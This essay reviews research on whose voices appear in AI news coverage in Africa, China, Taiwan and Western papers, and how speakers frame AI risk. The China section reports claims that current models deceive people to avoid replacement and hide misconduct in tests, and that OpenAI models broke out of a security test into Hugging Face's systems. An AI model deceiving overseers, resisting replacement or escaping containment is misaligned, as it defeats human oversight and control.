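*AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) examined who wrote 724 online articles with AI in the headline, published in 26 African countries between June 2022 and December 2023. The French news agency AFP supplied 15% of them, a technology site called Research Snipers 13% and Reuters 6%. Another 9% were press releases, which usually quote only the organisation making the announcement.

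African journalists, outlets and content creators wrote 29% of the articles, and Western news organisations and journalists wrote 26%. These figures don't clearly support Nkoala and colleagues' conclusion that Western authors dominate, since foreign authors come out ahead only when the 12% from Asian news organisations is added. To keep South Africa and Nigeria from dominating the sample, the researchers took at most about 100 articles from most of the large producers. Libya therefore contributed 85 articles to the initial sample and Nigeria 100, although the search had found more than twenty times as many from Nigeria. This is a sensible way to represent many countries, but it means the percentages don't describe what a typical African reader sees.

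An author's nationality is also a poor guide to who is quoted. In March 2023, the Ghanaian site Yen published one of the AFP stories under the headline "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics". It gave Ghanaian readers the views of an American billionaire and his critics. Another AFP story, on South Sudan's Eye Radio, reported that robots at a United Nations event said they could run the world better. Meanwhile, a Kenyan reporter can base a whole article on statements by Microsoft. Nkoala and colleagues found that the most frequent words in the articles included "Google", "Microsoft", "he" and "his" but no feminine pronouns, which suggests that the people mentioned were mostly men.

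### Opinion pages and political arguments

Company voices are less prominent when someone other than a news reporter chooses the subject. *Representations of Artificial Intelligence in Pakistani Newspapers* (Abbas and Ashfaq, 2025) examines all 37 opinion columns on AI found in three English-language dailies, *Dawn*, *Pakistan Today* and *The Nation*, between January 2023 and January 2024. Eleven weighed the risks and rewards of AI in general, six dealt with education, five with law and order, and only one with business. Abbas and Ashfaq classified 16 columns as neutral, 12 as positive and nine as negative. The columns were most optimistic about AI in the courts. The study didn't record who wrote the columns or whom they quoted, and it excluded the Urdu press.

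Party politics can also decide who speaks. In Brazil, Global Voices found three positions on a bill to regulate AI. The left-wing government and parts of civil society wanted Brazil to lead on regulation, the conservative right wanted rules that would give businesses security, and the free-market right said rules would hamper innovation. In Turkey, the ruling party, the opposition and the football federation all praised AI as unbiased. In Sudan, the army accused the rival Rapid Support Forces of using deepfakes to pretend its commander was still alive, which the force denied. Soldiers are a negligible group in most counts from rich countries, but they might well have come first in a count of Sudanese AI news in 2023. Global Voices found no influential AI storylines in El Salvador.

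### Do foreign executives and Western academics speak for AI?

Critics often argue that the people quoted about AI in poorer countries' news are American company heads and Western professors. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) makes a similar argument about Spanish-language news, on the grounds that the main companies have their headquarters in the Global North and that syndicated stories circulate between countries. Both facts make the claim plausible by showing where the influence could come from, but testing it would require looking at who is quoted.

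A researcher would have to record each quoted person's employer and country of work, and whether the newspaper wrote the story or bought it from an agency. The sample should include the languages most people read. The researcher should also separately count quotations from news events, such as Altman's visit to Delhi, and repeat the study for another imported technology.

Tuasikal showed that business dominates in Indonesia, but his business category doesn't separate foreign executives, such as the Microsoft chief executive who met President Joko Widodo in 2024 to discuss investment, from the founders of local start-ups. Nkoala and colleagues recorded where authors came from, but not where speakers did. In India, the summit gave foreign executives a very visible platform, while in ThePrint's story Indian executives discuss jobs without any foreign ones. This evidence makes it likely that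 company people are quoted most in several developing countries, but it doesn't show how many of them are foreign.

The claim about Western academics has less support. Academics of all nationalities made up 13% of Tuasikal's sources, and researchers wrote only 4% of the African articles, so Western academics could have had only a small share of this coverage.

Classifying people by nationality would also cause arguments. Pichai was born and educated in India but runs an American company. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom the Berlin summary of Mota's study cites on how much developing countries stand to lose from automation, was born in Istanbul and teaches at MIT. Recording birthplace and workplace separately would avoid this choice. For Indonesia, researchers could add both as columns to Tuasikal's list of 1,025 sources.

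## Who is quoted in China

The Communist Party or the state owns China's most authoritative news outlets. A British reporter who quotes a professor most likely does so because the professor was available, but *People's Daily* may also do so because an official wanted that view in print. Researchers have studied Chinese coverage of AI more closely than Indian coverage, but they have mostly analysed storylines and the organisations involved, and seldom the people quoted.

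### Outlets that speak for the Party

The Communist Party's Central Committee has run *People's Daily* directly since 1948. *Xi Jinping*, an analysis of the paper's headlines by Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, treats the paper more as a platform for political signals than as a source of news. President Xi Jinping appeared in close to 600 of its headlines in 2025, more than three times as many as Premier Li Qiang. When Xi met several heads of state at a summit that year, the paper ran a separate front-page article about each of them. This repetition displays rank, so the software count that Zai and colleagues ran on Western newspapers would probably put politicians first in *People's Daily* on any subject and mostly measure their seniority.

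Xinhua, the state news agency, supplies articles that newspapers and websites across the country reprint. *China Daily* publishes in English for foreign readers. *Qiushi* is the Central Committee's theoretical journal. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, belongs to the *People's Daily* group.

Commercial outlets have sometimes been bolder. The *People's Daily* group launched a popular city paper, the *Beijing Times*, in 2001. When a vice-mayor of Beijing faced corruption charges in 2006, the *Beijing Times* put the story prominently on its front page, while *People's Daily* ran a small note on page 4. Internet portals such as Sohu and Sina had less freedom to report because they could not employ teams of journalists, though they could repost articles from Party media and registered commercial offshoots. It is therefore hard for a portal to present a scientist as a news source unless a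 licensed outlet has interviewed them. The scientist can still write on the messaging app WeChat, where companies, ministries, newspapers and individuals publish through "public accounts" that work rather like newsletters.

The person named in a byline may not have written the article. *People's Daily* once published a commentary about friendship and basketball under the name of the American player LeBron James, whose representatives said he had only given interviews. In 2016, a journalism professor in New York found her name on a commentary attacking Western free speech. She told Lingua Sinica's colleagues that she had only spoken to a reporter by phone, about journalism ethics in general. A researcher counting authors would have wrongly recorded both people as independent foreign commentators.

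Editors at Party outlets work under official guidance, so when they quote an expert, it shows at least that they considered the view acceptable at the time. It doesn't show whether a government department requested the interview, an editor suggested it, or the expert had long been trying to get the subject covered.

### Companies and officials, even on WeChat

The largest study, *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2022), used software and close reading to compare 140,000 articles about AI published between 2015 and 2018 on WeChat and People's Daily Online, the website of the People's Daily newspaper. Coverage on the two was similar, although the researchers had expected WeChat writers to challenge the official view. Industry and political actors dominated on both.

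That result suggests that voices missing from the news may not appear on social media either. Companies and government agencies publish directly on WeChat, without going through reporters. Censorship may also hide some disagreement, since articles deleted before researchers collect their data are missing from the sample. The articles also predate ChatGPT by at least four years, and "dominated by" describes who features in the discussion, which is broader than who gets quoted.

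A content analysis of posts about AI ethics on WeChat public accounts and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, found a more varied group of participants, including scholars, people from the technology industry, journalists and members of the public, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The two findings are compatible because articles about products and plans naturally mention companies and ministries, whereas people who write about ethics are more likely to be scholars or worried users. The variety of participants doesn't show how many people read each of them.

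### Who matters in a story about schools

The main academic work on who gets a role in *China Daily*'s AI stories is about education. *Power and marginalization in discourse on AI in education* (Huang and Gadavanij, 2025) examines how the newspaper represented "social actors" between 2018 and 2023. Social actors are the people and groups that take part in the events described. Researchers look at whether a writer shows them acting or being acted upon, names them or treats them as part of a crowd, or leaves them out.

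The approach of Ferree and colleagues can detect a kind of marginalisation that a count of quotations misses. A teacher or pupil may appear in every article about AI in schools but be shown only as receiving technology that a ministry plans and a company supplies. China Daily's *AI opens up new opportunities as it closes urban-rural education gap* (2025) tells readers that the country is "riding the wave" of an AI-powered transformation, then introduces an English teacher at a middle school in Guiyang, in one of China's poorer provinces. Counting this named teacher would make ordinary people seem better represented. But the headline already gives the story's conclusion, and Ferree and colleagues would ask whether the teacher has standing. Since *China Daily* writes for foreigners, its choice of people may reflect the image that China presents abroad more than the choices a newspaper in Guiyang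 would make.

### Two provinces, and Taiwan

*The representation of artificial intelligence in China's regional media* (Smirnova, Ilchenko and Ju, 2026), a Moscow State University study, compared 343 items published in 2024 by two regional papers. *Dazhong Daily* is from Shandong, an industrial province in the north, and the *Yangcheng Evening News* is from Guangdong, the southern province where Huawei and Tencent are based.

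They found each paper's main themes with a version of TF-IDF, which gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others. To find ideas that belong together, they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log₂ [p(both words) ÷ (p(first word) × p(second word))]

If "AI" appears in 10% of passages and "factory" in 5%, they would appear together in 0.5% by chance. If they actually appear together in 2%, that is four times the expected rate, and the score is 2. The researchers then read 49 of the items closely.

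The Guangdong newspaper wrote about international trends and market logic, while Shandong's *Dazhong Daily* presented AI mainly as a tool for modernising industry and carrying out government policy. Smirnova and colleagues attribute the difference to the provinces' economies and institutions. That is plausible, but *Dazhong Daily* is the provincial Party committee's own newspaper and the Guangdong one is a popular evening paper, so they might differ in the same way even within a single province. The study measured words and themes, which gives only indirect evidence of whom each newspaper quotes. Nobody has counted the people quoted, but one would expect more officials and factory managers in Shandong and more technology executives in Guangdong.

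Taiwan is a useful comparison because its newspapers are mostly private and compete with one another. In the master's thesis *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) recorded the topics, emotional language, news sources and frames in a systematic sample of 988 articles on generative AI from ETtoday, Liberty Times Net, United Daily News and the *Economic Daily News*. The abstract doesn't give the share of each kind of source. It describes an overall storyline that combined optimism about technology with national pride, because reporters repeatedly linked generative AI to Taiwan's position in the semiconductor industry.

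So optimistic, patriotic AI coverage doesn't by itself show that a party is directing the press. Taiwanese reporters have a world-leading chip industry nearby and readers who work in it or own shares in it, and one of Kung's four outlets is a business daily. Stronger evidence of Party direction in China would be something missing from mainland papers, such as a kind of critic whom Taiwanese papers quote regularly.

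### Criticism that stays close to daily life

Chinese journalists publish critical work on AI. *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, published by Sixth Tone, an English-language site based in Shanghai, counts dozens of investigations by Chinese media into how AI affects people's lives and work. *Scrutinizing algorithms*, a study of critical and investigative AI reporting in China, concludes that reporters have to combine several roles to do such work under an authoritarian government, and that they have some freedom when the subject is AI.

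There may be room for such criticism because criticising a company's algorithm isn't necessarily criticising the state. *People's Daily* has done it too. In 2017, it attacked the recommendation software of the news app Toutiao in a commentary signed "Yu Sheng", probably a pseudonym according to *Arguing with Robots* in The China Story. The commentary complained that a robot chose what people read based only on whether it held their attention. The Party also had its own interest in the matter, as a friend of the *China Story* writer liked Toutiao because it filtered state media out of the feed.

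### Who gets room to discuss losing control of AI

Zeng Yi is one of the few Chinese scientists given space in a Party newspaper to discuss AI catastrophe. He is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. On 9 January 2026, People's Daily (人民日报) printed a dialogue between him and Peng Fei, one of its commentators, under the title *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people in every respect. Peng raised the optimist's objection that humanity has always learned to benefit from new technologies and limit their harms. Zeng Yi answered that superintelligence, unlike any earlier tool, might have a mind of its own.

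Five weeks later, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) gave foreign readers a shortened version, with some telling differences.

| | *People's Daily* | *China Daily* |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Why the world is paying attention | Better slow than sorry |
| Core risk named as misaligned goals and loss of control | yes | no |
| Current models deceive people to avoid replacement, and hide misconduct in tests | yes | no |
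| Who has most responsibility to prevent reckless development | especially developed countries with advanced technology | countries with advanced AI technologies |
| Advice to slow down a little | yes | yes |
| Disclaimer that the views may not be the paper's | no | yes |

Foreign readers got Zeng Yi's advice without the evidence about today's models that made it urgent, though an editor might have cut the example to save space, and such disclaimers are routine on opinion pages. The change in responsibility also matters because China calls itself a developing country, so the Chinese wording points mainly at other countries, while the English wording clearly includes China.

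Foreign scientists and executives get much of the remaining space. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website, then asked whether the danger was real. It cited Geoffrey Hinton, who at a conference in Shanghai put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%; Elon Musk; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who doubts the danger. Xi is the only Chinese person it names. Relying on foreigners also makes the problem look foreign, which suits a Party writer. Zhong Yan blames American policy for leaving AI to the market and cites the break-in as proof.

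Both commercial and Party outlets passed on American warnings about AI that September. A Guangming Online post, which Cowhig (2026) translated on his blog, carried a *Global Times* report based on material from the American site Axios. It said that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI out of control could destroy humanity within the decade. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"), published by Guancha (观察者网) on the same day, retells at length an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who argued that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. The article compares AI researchers to gardeners who grow something they can't explain. The year before, *China Daily* had published *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* by the Australian computer scientist Walsh (2025), who takes up the old worry that AI may threaten humanity but points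 out that Sam Altman gains from talking up his company's technology.

The government's spokespeople took a different line in the same week. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing rejected the American alarm as "fearmongering". The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on 13 September, and The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that he saw an immediate danger to political stability and the Party's hold on power. A minister can define the danger himself, without relying on a scientist. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes officials who had also been preparing for some of the risks that the Anthropic researchers described.

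Heads of Chinese AI companies have more often been quoted on superintelligence as a goal. In September 2025, Wu Yongming, who runs Alibaba, called human-level AI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate aim, according to a Jamestown Foundation article (Johnson, 2025). The company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), collects these remarks and suggests that Chinese companies have begun to believe in human-level AI but don't yet take superintelligence seriously, though Wu's remark doesn't fit that impression very well.

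Some executives do talk about risk. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column in the *Korea Times*, cites Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. The newspaper's keywords for the column include "Liang Wenfeng AI safety warning", a reference to the founder of DeepSeek. Because the column was written for foreign readers, it doesn't show how much coverage Chinese editors gave either man.

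### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, the magazine *Qiushi* published an article in its 22nd issue of the year that went further than any of the commentaries on its website. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

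The warning about survival comes near the end of a long paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, and Qing Yuan introduces it as more alarming than any of them. The next paragraph moves on to the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan quotes Xi and cites World Bank figures on who controls the industry, but cites no scientist to support the warning. The name Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, appears without a job title. A count of quoted experts would therefore miss one of the gravest warnings about AI in the Party press.

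Outsiders disagree about how much weight the journal's language on existential risk carries. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. The post also allows that the journal may only have been giving its own view, with no change in policy. It adds that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a burst of progress in AI, rather than systems that improve themselves faster and faster. That ambiguity affects how the danger would arise but doesn't soften the language about human survival.

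On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) repeated the sentence word for word in a short explainer, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?"), so *Qiushi*'s editors evidently didn't regard it as a slip. Repetition in Party media is a signal, though it would mean more if *People's Daily* or a senior leader had repeated the sentence.

The remedies are much more conventional. A second explainer, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), asks governments to draw red lines, keep AI under human control and leave industry room to experiment. Some of this wording matches Zhong Yan's July article almost exactly, which suggests both writers drew on an approved formula. Neither explainer repeats Zeng Yi's January proposal to slow down.

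### A display of decisions, or a place to influence them

Many observers think the experts quoted in the Chinese press show what leaders have already decided, and much of the evidence fits. *People's Daily* has published words under the names of people who never wrote them, and Zeng Yi ends his interview by recommending China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. Johnson seems too quick to extend this reasoning to executives, taking Wu's remark as a sign that the Party-state now considers human-level AI both attainable and necessary. Wu, the head of Alibaba, also has customers and investors to impress, and American executives say much the same without a party behind them.

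The rival view is that scientists can change policy, within limits, before leaders settle it. The best evidence comes from 2023, when regulators published strict draft rules for generative AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version, published three months later, included many of the scholars' suggestions. Scientists have also spoken to lawmakers directly. In 2018, Tan, a professor of computer vision, gave a lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (*Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, 2018).

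These cases show that experts can have influence, but not that they gained it by being quoted in the news. Tan addressed his audience in person, and the 2023 scholars worked through meetings and specialist articles. It is also hard to separate the scholars' achievements from those of Baidu and the others, since they all wanted similar changes. The arena may well be open while officials are drafting and close once they have finished, with most newspaper interviews coming afterwards. In that case, each view is right about a different stage.

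*People's Daily* printed Zeng Yi's advice to slow down, which *Qiushi*'s writers still hadn't adopted ten months later. This is hard to explain if experts are quoted only for display. Defenders of that view can reply that he asked only for a slightly slower pace and placed the heaviest duty on developed countries, so Beijing lost nothing by it. Their view would be harder to defend if a Chinese scientist used a Party newspaper to urge restraint on a named Chinese laboratory and a rule then imposed it.

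## What company, academic and government voices say about risk

A newsroom's choice of speakers affects what readers learn about AI's dangers only if different speakers raise different dangers. Zai and colleagues are among the few researchers who have checked whether they do. The table uses their hand count to break down the frames each group of speakers used. The last row combines progress, economic consequences, and boon and bane, the three frames in which a speaker can be for or against AI.

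| Frame | Companies | Scientists | Politicians | Civil society | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 37% | 37% | 35% | 32% | 40% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | 14% | 21% | 13% | 20% | 17% |
| Economic consequences | 18% | 12% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Boon and bane | 18% | 15% | 13% | 20% | 15% |
| Ethics and morality | 7% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Public accountability | 4% | 3% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
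| Negative side of a two-sided frame | 15% | 23% | 25% | 39% | 22% |

All the groups talked most about practical progress, and mostly in its favour. Politicians called for laws, education or self-regulation more than three times as often as companies or scientists did. Scientists and civil society talked more than the other groups about what is unknown or doesn't work yet. Companies were seldom negative, and even civil society was negative less often than positive.

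Only 21 of the 916 company frames presented AI as the downfall of humanity. That number predates ChatGPT, and warnings from the heads of AI companies have since become routine.

### What the regressions add

Zai and colleagues also put the question in a form that both the hand coding and the software could answer. For each frame, they fitted an equation of this kind:

amount of the frame in an article = baseline + b₁ × (politician present) + b₂ × (company present) + … + controls

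The controls are the date, the newspaper and the number of words. If b₁ is positive, articles with a politician contain more of the frame than otherwise similar articles without one. Both methods link politicians with public accountability and economic consequences, companies with economic consequences, and scientists with uncertainty and with boon and bane (utopian and apocalyptic storylines).

These co-occurrences describe articles, and a scientist's presence in an article doesn't mean the scientist used the frame. For example, the regressions link the "boon and bane" frame to scientists, but it makes up 15% of the frames they put forward themselves, the same as for journalists and less than for companies. Articles about salvation or doom apparently tend to include a scientist, who may be there to comment on someone else's grand claim. When scientists did use the frame, they were euphoric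 82% of the time.

The equation also can't show whether the choice of speaker or the topic came first. A minister may steer an article towards regulation, or a reporter writing about regulation may ring a minister. Zai and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because reporters seem to match speakers to their fields.

Each method is also biased. The coders recorded a speaker only together with a frame, so every extra speaker adds a frame and most links come out positive. The software divides an article's vocabulary among the frames, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others and many links come out negative, such as the one between companies and public accountability. Because the biases run in opposite directions, a link found by both methods is more trustworthy than a link found by only one.

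### Companies on benefits, jobs and catastrophe

Company speakers mostly talk about what AI will do for customers and the economy. Sanchis lists what chief executives have said on podcasts. Sundar Pichai called AI the most profound technology Google has worked on. The heads of four AI firms, including France's Mistral, discussed the race for chips and Europe's ability to compete. Denis Machuel, who runs the staffing company Adecco, said that talk of an AI "jobpocalypse" was oversold, disagreeing with Amodei's forecast for entry-level office work.

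When executives talk about jobs, their wording matters a great deal to their press coverage. CARMA's *Why your AI Messaging is losing its Audience* describes comments about AI and staff that the heads of two British banks made one day apart. Bill Winters of Standard Chartered called back-office employees "lower value human capital". The head of Barclays said that "a job is much more than a collection of tasks" and received far better coverage. Articles that quote a chief executive can still be unfavourable. Where the coverage linked executives to layoffs, 52% of the articles were negative and 18% positive.

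A few company heads go much further. In a June 2025 *New York Times* opinion article, Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He was arguing against a Senate proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years.

### Academics on limits, bias and control

In the hand count, academics talked about uncertainty more than any other group. How critical they are seems to depend on whether they are describing their own work. Vicsek and colleagues in Budapest and Utrecht recorded whether each source had a stake in the AI system under discussion. A university researcher who built the system, and may hope for funding, has a stake just as a vendor does. Of the articles that cited researchers and engineers from outside companies, 43% were mainly positive and 34% mainly negative. The team attributes the positive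 lean partly to the many experts who were describing tools they were developing.

More than half of the articles in that study mentioned AI's technical limits, and a quarter mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality. Hardly any discussed a threat to humanity's existence. Those articles are from 2021 and 2022, and academics have discussed the loss of human control more often since then. In June 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the *Financial Times* to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who had proposed "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. Harari warned that such companies could exploit legal and political systems with no human accountable for them.

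### Officials on growth, security and regulation

In his own article, published four days earlier in the same newspaper, Milei treated regulation mainly as a way to attract investment, and wanted light rules and low taxes for AI firms. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, complaining on a podcast about alarming talk from company heads. "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public," he said.

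Officials also emphasize growth outside the news. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, collected 6,421 statements that German parties, firms, interest groups, scientists and ministries made in parliament, government consultations and quality newspapers. Most speakers discussed AI in terms of technology and innovation, and civil rights came up less. The governing parties stressed the issues in their own national AI strategy, while the opposition raised quite different ones. Firms, business groups and scientists all pushed for attention to education and domestic commerce, so the scientists did less to balance the views of business than one might hope.

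*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by AI committees in American states with research papers, mostly on how people interact with computers. Similar shares of the reports (44%) and the papers (46%) cover misinformation, but 57% of the papers mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, against only 13% of the reports. The papers come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database built from documents that classify AI risks, so they probably name more dangers than a typical research paper. The gap is still very wide, which suggests that state legislators were a poor source on catastrophic risk.

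Studies disagree about whether politicians are optimistic about AI. In the articles that Vicsek and colleagues analysed, 63% of those citing officials or politicians were mainly negative and only 14% mainly positive. Zai and colleagues found politicians among the most euphoric speakers. The results differ partly because Zai and colleagues treat public accountability as neither positive nor negative, so a senator who demands a ban on facial recognition doesn't count as a critic. Vicsek and colleagues judged the tone of the whole article, which may cite a senator because something has already gone wrong.

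Officials are also the people journalists most often hold responsible for AI. In Sanchis's analysis, 35% of the coverage that assigned responsibility gave it to governments and regulators and 32% to AI companies. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, similarly found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* assigned responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. But when Carma asked the public who should answer for harm or mistakes by AI systems, 33% said the companies that develop them and only 10% said governments.

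### Civil society on who gets hurt

Campaigners usually speak for particular people who stand to lose, such as workers, minorities or artists whose work trained a system. They are very critical when they appear in the news. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, seven of the eight articles that cited an activist were mainly negative, though eight articles out of 208 are too few to support many other conclusions.

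In the hand count, the ethics frame makes up only 9% of civil society's frames, slightly less than for scientists. One reason is that the group contains more non-scientific experts than campaigners. Another may be that reporters call campaigners about specific abuses, and an abuse with a culprit falls under the negative side of progress.

The gravest language from outside government and business in 2026 came from Pope Leo XIV, who warned in one of the headlines Sanchis collected that AI-directed warfare leads to a "spiral of annihilation". Non-profit groups disagree about such language. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the thinking of people who fear extinction, people who want AI development to speed up, and scholars who study its present harms, using one founding text for each. The first group's text is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), and the scholars' text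 is by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (2022). Both institutes are non-profits, so a count that puts them in one civil society category combines two groups that disagree about which danger comes first.

### Tone and trust

The clearest evidence that sources matter for tone comes from comparing articles by whether anyone in them had an interest in the product. Vicsek and colleagues sorted their 208 articles like this:

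| People cited | Articles | Mainly positive | Mainly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI system | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The pattern is strong, but differences between the newspapers explain part of it. The *Wall Street Journal* supplied nearly half of the articles, and 58% of its coverage was mainly positive, compared with 38% at the *New York Times* and 29% at the *Washington Post*. A business paper runs more stories about new products, and those stories tend to be more positive no matter whom the reporter quotes.

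Journalists can also challenge a source's claims without quoting a second source. Of the *New York Times* articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% were still mainly negative, because the reporters voiced the doubts themselves. At the *Wall Street Journal* the figure was 7%.

Sanchis found a similar ranking worldwide in the first half of 2026. Coverage with comments from chief executives was the most positive, and coverage with journalists' own comments was the most negative. Her firm also asked 6,300 people in 19 countries whose voices they trusted when forming an opinion about AI. Academics came first, although the coverage featuring them was more balanced and often critical. Almost half trusted journalists. Chief executives, the most visible group, were among the least trusted.

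She concludes that audiences value expertise and independence more than optimism. She may be right, but people might give much the same answers about banking or food safety, in which case the ranking would have little to do with AI. The survey also measured trust in types of people, and respondents may feel differently about a particular executive. Tone here means the tone of the article, so an angry story about a chief executive's layoffs counts as negative even if he was cheerful.

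### Do company voices produce hype?

In the Pulitzer Center (2025) study, Fermiano and Goerg make the common criticism that industry and the media spread hype by stressing AI's revolutionary powers without examining whether the tools work. Vicsek and colleagues tested a similar claim by looking for *hype rhetoric*, meaning claims that AI is game-changing or comparable to fire or electricity, and *disappointment rhetoric*, meaning remarks that it has fallen short of its promises.

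Most of the articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was the more common of the two. A *New York Times* article, for example, treated IBM's Watson system as a lesson in "technological hype and hubris". Hype usually took up a sentence or two, mostly in quotes from industry people with a stake in the product.

The other evidence against the charge comes from João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and *Folha de S.Paulo*, which covers June 2020 to September 2023, including ChatGPT's first ten months. According to the University of Manchester summary, the reporting often reflected tension and uncertainty about where AI was going. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also presented its spread as unavoidable, even when they were unsure where it would lead. Magalhães thinks this still suited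 the companies, and says "journalists have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". Readers who believe a technology is unavoidable have less reason to ask whether a government should stop it.

There is evidence on the other side. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied six companies' chatbot pages, statements by prominent technology figures and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He describes a hype that rests on four things:

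- presenting language models as if they were stores of knowledge
- panic about eerie chatbot behaviour
- a spectacle of battle between technology giants
- talk of apocalypse or of a near-religious calling

Bareis gives a good account of how company statements and newspaper excitement reinforce each other. But he assumed there was hype and set out to explain it, so his study can't show how much of the coverage was hype. His definition of hype also requires the promises to be exaggerated and implausible, which is what the two sides dispute.

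Nielsen's essay on the subject relies mainly on Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, which found that most coverage was positive and framed AI in economic terms. Positive coverage isn't necessarily hype, since an accurate report on a useful medical tool is also positive. The balance is also shifting. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a study of established American news media, finds that they had moved beyond early optimism to cover disinformation, lost jobs and existential risk. In Carma's figures, the positive share of coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the negative share rose by 15 points to 28%, although the two periods cover different sets of countries.

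In leading newspapers, articles that quote only sources with a stake in the subject are much more favourable, but company voices don't turn AI news as a whole into hype. They could still do so in other outlets. Many articles on the Indonesian news sites that Tuasikal analysed apparently had a single source, and nobody has tested whether the tone of those articles depends on who is quoted.

Cautious coverage isn't necessarily accurate, either. The newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied rarely used the word "superintelligence" and mostly criticised it when they did, and their reporters stressed AI's limits in the year before ChatGPT. In March 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein said that "person after person", from AI laboratories and from government, had told him that human-level AI was about to arrive. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, similarly treated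 the claim as part of a hype cycle. AI has advanced so fast since then that Klein's sources now look better informed than they did at the time.

### Why company heads warn of extinction

Some company leaders have warned that their own products might kill everyone, which doesn't fit the picture of industry as the source of good news. In 2023, the heads of leading AI laboratories and many academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Observers have explained such warnings from companies in three ways.

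The simplest explanation for the company heads' warnings is that they mean them. The computer scientist David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call these concerns a "corporate PR stunt", because researchers had held them for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that the laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders don't yet know about. Frightening the public can also hurt the companies. An NBC News poll found that only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, and several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban it.

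Krueger says executives who fear what they are building carry on because they are desperate. They think they are a few years from something that frightens them and want someone to defuse the race, but they don't believe anyone will. He allows that they may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Fortune quotes Amodei as saying that his company works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Such pressure explains why a sincere person might carry on, but someone who only wanted to look sincere could also cite it.

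The second reading is that the warnings are advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raises tens of billions of dollars while warning about AI. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* notes that Amodei published a long essay on the dangers while his company was seeking money at a valuation of $350 billion. Axios says alarming talk works for fundraising but scares consumers, which would explain why a firm might use it despite the polls.

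The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the big laboratories raise money so often that almost any essay would coincide with a funding round. If warnings of doom sold AI so well, one would also expect the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia to use them, since they have products to sell too. Instead, they have mostly played the danger down.

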